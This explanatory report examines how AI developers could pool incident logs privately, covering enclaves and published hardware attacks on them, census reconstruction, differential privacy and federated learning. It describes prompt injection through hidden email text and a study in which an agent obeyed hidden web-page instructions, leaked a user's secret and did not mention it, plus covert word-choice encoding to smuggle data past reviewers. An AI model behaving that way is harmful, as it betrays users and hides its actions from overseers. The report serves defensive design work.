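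OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that hides records from its own staff. Its earlier safety checks for customers with zero-retention contracts looked at each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says the new system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a limited warning. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI is developing a version that would store it on OpenAI's own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, while Anthropic required businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days.

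Private Safety Processing covers one developer and its customers, so D wouldn't learn from it that A had received the same email. But it can search for patterns that aren't on any list, which an oblivious lookup can't do. To find such a pattern, a program has to process the content itself, and the customers have to trust that program and the machine it runs on.

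## Pooling raw logs inside secure hardware

An enclave lets a program read several companies' full logs on a computer whose operator is not supposed to see any of the text. The program could find white-text emails that an attacker had reworded for each victim, which an oblivious lookup would miss. It could also connect A's and D's logs when an attack passes from one company's agent to the other's. But the companies would have to trust the chip and anyone with physical access to it. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with such access could defeat the protection with less than $1,000 of equipment.

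### From source code to report

Suppose the five developers want a quarterly report on emails with hidden instructions. They could produce it like this:

1. They agree on a program. It uses a language model to find the emails, groups those that seem to come from the same attacker, and counts how many developers each group has reached. Engineers from all five companies read the source code.
2. Each company compiles the program and computes its hash. If they all get the same fingerprint, they publish it in an append-only log.
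3. The operator loads the program into an enclave. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Each developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If the operator has added a line that saves a copy of the logs, the fingerprints won't match.
4. Each developer encrypts its logs, then sends the decryption key through a connection that ends inside the enclave. The operator stores the encrypted files but can't open them.
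5. The program reads all 15 records and fills in the agreed form: one group, four emails, three developers. Nothing else may leave. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is gone.

Any change to the program, even a bug fix, changes the fingerprint, so the developers would have to approve the program again. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private AI systems, lists software updates as one of the unsolved problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about safety checks on such systems.

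### The OpenMined pilot

OpenMined, which makes software for analysing data without seeing it, tried this procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. They wanted to test an AI model without showing the institute the model or the developer the test questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

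GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined AMD's SEV-SNP technology with an Nvidia H100, the first AI processor to offer this kind of protection.

Each organisation also made a fake version of its asset in the same format. A researcher could write the test program, try it on the fakes, and then submit it for approval. After both organisations had reviewed and signed the code, they sent the real assets to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and only the researcher who proposed the test received the results. Fake logs would help an AI exchange in the same way, because it is hard to write a program for records that nobody may look at.

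Under this arrangement, the institute never received the model's weights, Anthropic never saw the questions, and Microsoft was meant to see neither. The pilot did nothing to hide the model's design, so the researcher could see all of it. This would have revealed trade secrets if the model had been one of Anthropic's own.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a browser. Five rival developers would probably need far longer to approve a program that reads their customers' email.

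The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly approve and run a computation on assets they kept hidden from each other. It didn't test the enclave's security, because the model was already public and Trask and colleagues report no attempt to break in. They also left open whether the method works for models that need many processors at once. The timing of messages between those processors might reveal something about the model.

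### Summaries of how people use AI

An exchange would mostly analyse conversations and agent logs, as AI companies already do with their own records. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, groups users' conversations by subject and summarises each group. These conversations all come from one provider, Anthropic, which already holds them, so Clio does not hide them from the company.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google has built that is supposed to hide the records from Google as well. A user's device encrypts a record and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A key service running in an enclave gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading, the device checks that both the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. A small language model, Gemma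 3 4B, then runs in another enclave and sorts each record into a category. The system adds random noise to the totals before Google's analysts see them. Google has used it to find which topics come up in transcripts from its Recorder app.

The analysts can change the language model's instructions without changing the approved policy. Even if they told the model to look for one person's record, the noise would limit what the answer revealed about any single upload. This gives analysts back some of the freedom they would have with a central store to ask unplanned questions.

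The system would be less useful for comparing incidents. It reads one upload at a time and clears the model's memory in between, so it could label A's email "hidden instructions" but could not detect that D's email resembled it. Google also designed it for billions of uploads a day, and the noise could easily hide the pattern in a total of 15. An exchange could link the emails by letting the program read all the records together, but it would lose this guarantee.

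Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the operator may still learn something from the length of the encrypted files and from the programs' timing and memory use. If C's file is seven times as long as D's, the operator can guess at their incident counts without decrypting anything. C and D could prevent this by padding their files to the same agreed length.

With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only a limited warning about a customer, so it can't check the conversations if the customer disputes the warning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that customers can investigate a warning using their own records and share relevant details when they appeal. If an exchange's enclave attributed a group of incidents to C's agent and C disagreed, somebody would likewise have to open C's logs.

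OpenAI has also begun to use attested hardware for ordinary requests to its models. Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was trying it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Like the Google system, it handles requests to one provider from its own customers, not logs pooled by rivals.

### Three attacks on the hardware

All these systems require participants to trust the chip's manufacturer, its signing keys and whoever controls the machine. The manufacturer decides which chips can sign valid attestations. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the analysis.

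Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed how much the security of this hardware depends on who controls the machine. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, and a group mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and then TEE.fail. All three place a small device between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. The costs in the table come from KU Leuven, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies.

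| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server |
| Products affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; indirectly, Nvidia's protection for AI processors |
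| What it exposed | On Intel, the enclave's data; on AMD, a way to plant back doors | The key that signs attestations | Intel's attestation keys, and secret keys inside protected programs |
| Vendors' reply | Intel and AMD: outside the protection they offer | Intel: outside the protection it offers | Intel and AMD: outside the protection they offer |

The attacks exploit the way servers encrypt memory. If a program stores the same value in the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An attacker who watches the memory can recognise repeated values and work out what they are, much as someone can test guesses against a list of hashed internet addresses. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel changed the method so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

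Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made the danger seem remote. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM's creators thought such an attack might come from dishonest cloud employees, data-centre technicians or police, or from someone tampering with memory modules before delivery.

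A stolen attestation key does more damage than a look inside one machine, because its holder can sign a statement that the approved program is running in a genuine enclave while running a different program on an unprotected computer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with unprotected AI workloads that passed Nvidia's checks. An exchange's operator could use a stolen key to deceive the five developers in the same way. The signature and fingerprint in step 3 would both look correct, so the developers would send their keys, and the operator could read every log without their noticing.

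An enclave would still improve on an ordinary central store. An analyst at MITRE can read the airlines' data by opening a file, whereas the operator of an enclave would have to attack the hardware. An intruder who came in over the internet, as at CISA, would also need physical access, unless they found another flaw in the chip or the program.

### Fixes and workarounds in 2026

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access. It declined to request a CVE number, but said an optional setting on two newer generations of its Xeon processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After the third attack, Intel added its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected products in *TEE.fail* (2025) and maintained its position. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution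 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix.

The manufacturers have a reasonable case if their customers already trust the data centre's guards and locks, but an exchange would buy the same chips so that it didn't have to trust the operator.

AMD has sometimes released fixes for physical attacks that it considers outside its responsibility. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced new firmware in December 2025 for a different attack of this kind. Memory encryption is harder to repair because it is part of the processor. In a 2026 poster on their attack, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel had said no software update could change the encryption on current chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for protecting enclaves against physical attacks, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic.

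Some users of enclaves have therefore begun to check where a machine is. The WireTap paper, quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, advised networks not to accept machines from just anybody. A network can go further and accept only particular processors that it knows are in secure buildings. The five developers could do this easily, since they need only one or two machines. A key stolen from any other server would then be useless, but people with access to the approved machines could still attack them, so the developers would have to seal the racks, send inspectors or find a data centre they all trusted.

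Using different manufacturers and separate operators helps with part of the problem. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse one another's enclaves across different types of hardware. In a simple version for the exchange, a university with an Intel machine and a cloud company with an AMD machine could each hold half of the decryption key, so breaking into one machine would expose only that half. But the analysis program needs readable logs, and anyone who controlled the machine it ran on could read them too. Intel and AMD servers also share the weakness in memory encryption, so one technician with access to both buildings might be able to attack both machines with much the same equipment.

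Public logs help the developers check that the operator has shown them all the same program. In Google's system, anyone can rebuild the approved programs from the published source code and compare the fingerprints. This check detects a secretly altered program only if someone performs it, and it does not detect a machine with a stolen attestation key.

Participants can also check that the operator isn't restarting a trustworthy program from outdated records. An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it shuts down, so it has to save its records outside in encrypted form. The operator can't read the saved copy but can restart the program from an older one, which has no record of what the program has done since. Suppose the rules allow one report a quarter. The operator could get the report on all five developers, restart the program from a copy made before that report, and request another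 without C's logs. Comparing the two reports would reveal C's share.

Google's key service prevents this by keeping its record of past uses with the decryption keys, so restarting the service to wipe the record would also destroy the keys. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) instead has randomly chosen participants approve each step. A dishonest server may control some participants, but it can't arrange for those to be the ones chosen. If it controlled a tenth of them and needed eight random approvals, for example, it would succeed about once in 100 million attempts. Takagi and Hasegawa designed this for large numbers of phones. Five developers could all check every run, although one that didn't respond would hold up the others.

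### When the approved program leaks the logs

Even if the chip is sound and nobody has tampered with the machine, the approved program may release too much. In the simplest case, its rules permit this. If the developers let the program write a free-text summary "with examples", the summary may quote A's system prompt or the accounting firm's client list, and the attestation will correctly show that the approved program wrote it.

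A malicious program could also hide information in a summary that looks harmless. Each choice between two interchangeable words, such as "big" and "large", can encode the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 40 such choices are enough to spell any eight-letter name. If the program could issue only one of eight standard warnings at a time, each warning could encode three answers, and the same name would take 13 warnings. A short list of permitted outputs therefore slows a leak and makes it easier to notice, since 13 warnings in a quarter with 15 incidents would look odd.

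The logs could cause a leak because they contain working attacks. The language model in the enclave has to read the white text that fooled A's agent, and might obey it too. If the developers gave the model no email tool, it could not send an email, but it could still copy the client list into its summary.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar failure. A user gave an invented secret to an agent running in a protected environment and asked the agent not to share it. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to an outside address. The agent did so, then told the user the opening hours without mentioning that it had sent the secret.

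The CORDE system lets the user discover such a leak but doesn't prevent it. Before any of the user's data leaves the enclave, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. In the demonstration, the user could find the secret in the log and ask for an investigation. Recording everything added only 0.44% to the time agents took on a set of test tasks.

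The log runs in its own enclave, but a company could still create a split view by running two such logs, both of which would pass attestation. CORDE gives each log a unique key, and the enclave that processes the data must report which log it writes to. Users can then check that they are reading that log.

Shiina and colleagues assume that a company won't do anything that leaves evidence for users to find. They accept that the company could hide a secret in an innocent-looking message and that users might not recognise it. They also don't cover results that combine several users' data, which an exchange would produce. If all five developers could read every entry in the log, a leaked client name would reach A's four rivals as well as the operator. If only A could read the entry, the system would first have to know that the name came from A's records.

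For a quarterly report, each contributor could examine the draft before anyone else received it. Contributor A could run software on its own computers to search the draft for its clients' names and passages from its system prompt. The search would catch a copied name but probably miss one hidden in the choice of words. Engineers reviewing the program's source code might find the lines that hide names this way, but there would be no such lines if the language model had learned to do it in training.

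The safest output would be a count and a standard warning to A, D and E that their records matched. A could then decide whether to send the others the white text.

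## What statistics and model updates reveal

A series of published counts can reveal the records behind it, even when each count looks harmless. If the total is 15 for all five developers and 11 without E, subtraction reveals E's 4, just as it revealed C's 7 earlier. This is called a differencing attack. With enough published figures, similar arithmetic can rebuild a whole database, as the US Census Bureau found when it attacked its own 2010 census. The numbers that companies exchange to train a shared AI model can also expose records.

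### Rebuilding the 2010 census

When the Bureau published individual records from the 2010 census, it released only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It was less strict with tables because it assumed that individuals could not be identified from totals. It published more than 150 billion statistics, nearly 500 for each person counted. Many described single blocks, some with only one resident. The main protection was swapping, which exchanged some households' records between places before the Bureau made the tables.

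In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, most of whom had worked for the Bureau, tested that assumption using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They treated every published figure as an equation and had a computer look for a list of people that satisfied all the equations. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018) had explained this approach.

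A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. One census table shows exactly one man aged 67 to 69, another shows exactly one white man in that age group, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lived there can conclude that the census file listed him as white and non-Hispanic.

The computer also calculated how different another list could be and still fit the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, no other list fitted when ages were grouped into 38 bands. An attacker could run this check without any confidential data. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the 34 tables, they could be certain about only 83 million people, 14 million fewer.

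The researchers then compared their list with the confidential census responses. The list matched 46.6% of people on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity, and 91.9% when they used age bands instead of exact ages. Most of the mismatches therefore had the right age band but the wrong exact age.

The rebuilt records had no names. To add them, the researchers looked for people of the same sex and age on the same block in a list with names. They tried a list bought from marketing companies around 2010, and then the census's own names, ages and addresses as a stand-in for a very accurate list.

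| List of names | People matched to a rebuilt record | Matches confirmed, with the right race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 57.9% | 23.9% |
| Census data | 97.0% | 75.5% |

### Would guessing do as well?

The Bureau had been releasing early results since 2019, and critics thought luck explained most of them. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people. A randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the 46.48% the Bureau was then reporting. They also noticed that the Bureau did better on large blocks, where reconstruction should be harder but lucky matches are more likely.

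Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation let one real person match several invented ones, whereas they allowed each person only one match. But they concede that, with the commercial list, guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity gave 76.3 million confirmed matches, more than the 68.5 million from the reconstruction.

Guessing rarely works for people who differ from their neighbours. About 3.4 million people had a race or ethnicity that was unusual for their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. Using the accurate list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record and got race and ethnicity right for 95%, compared with 2.5% for the guesser.

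Ruggles has since objected that an outsider can't tell which matches are correct. Checking that only one list is possible partly answers this, but it confirms what was in the swapped file, not what people told the census. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% of the swapped records agreed with the original responses.

Another critique, *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, argues that race and ethnicity can be inferred even more precisely from data protected by the Bureau's newer method. Abowd and colleagues think this kind of argument confuses what can be guessed about a person from statistics on a population with what that person's own answer reveals. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020, so anyone can guess that a resident called Jane Doe is white. That guess would be just as good if she had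 never filled in the form, and her privacy suffers only if her own answer improves it.

The critics seem right that the national match rates exaggerated the danger, but the Bureau seems right about the danger to people who stand out. An AI exchange would have many records that stand out, such as Developer D's only incident, which would be easier to identify because no other records are similar.

### How many answers are too many

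Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim predicted such attacks in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their result concerns a database of n records, each with a secret digit xᵢ that is 0 or 1. For AI incidents, the digit might show whether incident i involved a client database. A question picks a set of records, Q, and asks for the sum of their digits. The answer, a(Q), may be wrong by up to a margin m:

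|a(Q) − Σ xᵢ| ≤ m, adding up over the records in Q

Suppose the exchange answers this question for every possible set. An attacker then looks for a list of digits that fits all the answers to within m. Any such list is wrong in at most 4m places.

If there are k records where the true digit is 1 and the attacker has 0, their true sum is k and the attacker's sum is 0. The exchange's answer for this set is within m of both sums, so k can't be more than 2m. By the same argument, there are at most another 2m records where the true digit is 0 and the attacker has 1.

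With 15 incidents there are 32,768 possible sets. If the exchange answered for every set and was never off by more than 1, the attacker would get at least 11 of the 15 digits right.

Nobody would answer that many questions about 15 incidents, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker can succeed with far fewer. If the error in each answer, m, is small compared with the square root of the number of records, n (m = o(√n)), a computer can very likely rebuild nearly the whole database from about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions in a practical amount of time. For a million records √n is 1,000, so errors of a few dozen would give little protection against someone who could keep asking. An exchange therefore has to limit its answers or make them considerably less accurate.

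### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the Jane Doe test into a formula. Let x be the exchange's records, and let x′ be the same records with one contribution removed or changed. A program M that adds random noise to its answers is differentially private, with parameter ε, if this holds for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, no output can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with D's incident in the data as without it. Suppose a journalist knows about the other 14 incidents and thinks there is a 50% chance that D had one. The published answer can raise that estimate to 73% at most.

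The usual way to add noise to a total is to draw it from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which makes large errors exponentially rarer than small ones. If one contribution can change the total by at most Δ, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε. The developers must decide whether "one contribution" means a single incident or everything a developer reports. In the second case, they must also cap each developer's count, here at 10.

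| What the noise hides (ε = 1) | Δ | Standard deviation | Where the published total would fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 1.4 | 12 to 18 |
| One developer's whole count | 10 | 14 | −15 to 45 |

The smaller amount of noise leaves a usable total, but it doesn't hide that C had many incidents. C's seven incidents together can make an output e⁷ (about 1,100) times as likely, so C gets hardly any protection. The larger amount hides C's count, but the developers can learn almost nothing from the resulting total.

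A less strict ε of 5 would reduce the larger figure to 2.8. Some outputs could then be 148 times as likely with C's true count as with a different one, so C might not consider its secret safe.

More contributors would solve this problem, because the noise depends on how much one developer can change the result, not on how many take part. If 1,000 developers had 3,000 incidents between them, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hardly matter.

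### Rare events

Safety researchers often care most about events that have happened only once or twice, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server. Noise can hide these rare events completely, even when it barely affects the counts of common ones.

Suppose the exchange publishes a count of such events each quarter, adding enough noise to hide one incident (ε = 1). It raises an alarm whenever the published count is above 3.

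| True number of events | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 82% |

The exchange would probably notice four events but would miss a single event 93% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real events but cause more false alarms. Better mathematics can't avoid this, because the 6.8% chance of detecting a single event is e times the 2.5% false-alarm rate, which is the limit that differential privacy sets. Differential privacy ensures that one incident hardly affects the output, so the output hardly shows whether it happened. D would have to report such an event directly to someone who could act on it.

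Census users have a similar problem with small places. TPM's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* quotes attendees' notes from a 2026 conference, according to which an official said that small groups have been the hardest to protect and that privacy measures have hurt their data the most.

### Running out of questions

Each new answer reveals a little more, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. An exchange can set a total, called a privacy budget, and divide it among its questions. If a budget of 1 is split evenly over ten questions, each gets 0.1. The noise needed to hide one incident then rises from 1.4 to 14, and the noise needed to hide a developer's count rises to 141. Under more refined accounting, the total ε grows more slowly if the developers accept a slightly weaker guarantee.

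For example, the total with E's records uses budget for all five developers, while the total without them uses it only for A, B, C and D. If each total is released at ε = 1 with enough noise to hide one incident, subtracting the second from the first would still give an estimate of E's 4 that is typically off by about 2. With enough noise to hide a whole developer, the estimate would typically be off by about 20.

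If every incident belongs to exactly one of eight categories and the exchange is hiding single incidents, it can publish all eight counts with no more privacy loss than publishing one, because each incident affects only one count. Anyone can also add up or graph figures that the exchange has already published without further privacy loss.

Each quarter's new incidents start with an unused privacy budget, but the developers stay the same, so each developer's use adds up. If C's count uses 1 each quarter, C will have used 12 after three years, and some series of outputs could then be about 163,000 times as likely with C's true history as with a different one. If the developers had agreed on a lifetime budget of 12, the exchange would then have to stop publishing anything based on C's data. Routine totals might also use most of the budget, leaving little for an analyst's urgent question.

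### The Census Bureau's noise and the 2026 ban

The Bureau used differential privacy to protect the detailed tables from its 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the same method to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. The share of people they matched using age bands fell from 91.9% to 36.6%. For the people who stood out most, the attack was right only about 22% of the time, roughly as often as guessing each race in proportion to its share of the block's population. Swapping half of all households instead would have left the attack right at least 76% of the time.

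In 2025 the Bureau decided to use this kind of noise in the 2030 census to protect the total population of each block, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* explains. The following June, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order banning "noise infusion" from the statistics of the Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or giving ranges, and may withhold them as a last resort. The policy covers the confidentiality of organisations as well as people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau interprets the ban as including swapping, its main protection in 2010.

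A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). An AI exchange could face the same complaint, particularly if the noise led it to publish an impossible count, such as −6 incidents among its members.

Protecting data without noise also has drawbacks. In its own simulation, the Bureau could release only 10% of the figures in one set of employment statistics using the permitted methods, according to Georgetown CCF's *change to census data processing methods threatens health policy research* (2026). Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau, told TPM that people can often undo the permitted methods. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that a ban leaves the trade-off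 between privacy and detail in place.

The order could affect AI incident data if NIST ran an exchange, since NIST is also part of the Department of Commerce. The order's detailed instructions name only the two statistical agencies, but it also describes any use of noise infusion as inconsistent with the department's policies.

### Training a shared detector

Companies may want statistics less than a working tool, such as a program that recognises emails with hidden instructions. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of the program on its own records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the updates, sends out the improved program, and starts another round. Unlike a federated query, this doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand exactly what to count.

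*Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science* (Li, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have used the team's federated learning software in work on biomedicine, electricity grids and astrophysics. It recommends a trial with public or synthetic data before anyone uses private records.

*SECUREVENT* (Liang, 2026) proposes federated learning for security logs, which resemble agent logs more closely. Liang used a prototype to compare ways of detecting attacks in 3,600 five-second periods of artificial data, but didn't test federated training.

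### Reading an email from an update

A record can be easy to recover from a model update. Suppose a simple detector counts certain words in an email, multiplies each count by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability that the email is an attack. Developer A trains it on a single attack email. The detector starts with a probability of 0.5, so its error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, standard training raises the constant by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and each weight by 0.05 times that word's count.

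| | "client" | "forward" | "invoice" | "refund" | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in A's email | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Change that A sends | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Change divided by 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

The coordinator divides the changes by 0.05 to get the exact word counts. If the detector has a weight for every word in the language, the coordinator learns every word in the email, though not their order.

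Training on more emails before sending an update makes this harder. Suppose A adds a harmless email that mentions "invoice" twice and "refund" once. The changes to the weights become 0.15, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.05, and the change to the constant becomes 0, so the coordinator can no longer divide by it. But the coordinator can still see that "client" and "forward" appeared somewhere. A word that occurs in only one email, such as the attacker's address, changes its own weight regardless of how many other emails are included. Many language models have a similar weakness because their first layer stores a separate row of numbers for each word or part of a word, and a basic training step changes only the rows for text it has processed.

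Repeated updates also give the coordinator more equations about the same emails, much as extra tables did for the census. The risk therefore depends on how A trains. An update from one step on one incident can reveal nearly all of that incident. It would be much harder to reconstruct 100,000 varied sessions from a single update made after many training steps on them, even if some rare words could still be recovered.

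### Hiding the updates from the coordinator

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number. One company adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose A, D and E want to change one weight by 15, 5 and 10 hundredths. A and D share the number 40, A and E share 22, and D and E share 31.

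| Developer | Real change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | +40 + 22 | 77 |
| D | 5 | −40 + 31 | −4 |
| E | 10 | −22 − 31 | −43 |
| Sum | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The masks cancel out and leave 30. Real systems use modular arithmetic so that the size of a number reveals nothing. If E disconnects before sending its number, A's and D's numbers add up to 73 instead of 20, because the masks they shared with E remain in the total. Designers handle this by giving the other participants pieces of the information needed to remove those masks.

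Even with secure aggregation, C can subtract its own update from the sum to get the combined update of the other participants, which reveals more about each of them in a group of five than among a million phones. Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to find. B could send updates that teach the detector to ignore a certain attack, and the coordinator couldn't inspect B's updates separately from the others.

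The companies can also add noise to their updates. If each of the five adds a fifth of the variance, they don't have to trust a coordinator to do it. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that dishonest participants can weaken this protection. If the other four colluded and removed their noise, the standard deviation protecting C would fall from 14 to about 6.

### What a dishonest coordinator can do

A coordinator can try to get around secure aggregation by tampering with the detector program it sends out. It could send C a version with a part that switches on only for emails mentioning a particular client, and send the others a version that produces no changes. The sum would then be C's update alone, and the tampered part would carry information only from emails about that client. The five developers could detect that they had been sent different versions by comparing fingerprints of the program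 before training. They would also have to inspect the program itself, in case the coordinator had sent everyone the same tampered version.

Takagi and Hasegawa describe a less obvious attack on systems that reuse noise. Some training methods subtract part of one round's noise in the next round to keep errors from building up. In a simplified version, suppose the true sum in round one is 30 and the noise is 12, so the coordinator sees 42. In round two, the system subtracts the 12 and adds fresh noise. The coordinator secretly runs round two many times with invented participants whose updates are all zero. Each result is fresh noise minus 12, and the fresh noise averages out over many runs, so the average result is close to −12. The coordinator can then subtract the 12 from 42 to recover the true sum.

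Real participants wouldn't notice the repeated rounds because they wouldn't take part in them. Takagi and Hasegawa infer this danger from how the method works. Their experiments measured the overhead of having randomly chosen participants check each round, but not how often such an attack would succeed. Five developers that all checked every round would be harder to deceive.

Even an honest coordinator has to give the companies the finished detector. If A suspected that C had received a certain attack, A could run that attack's text through the detector and see whether the score was unusually high for an email of that kind. Adding noise during training would limit what A could learn, but with only five companies, hiding everything C had contributed might take enough noise to spoil the detector.
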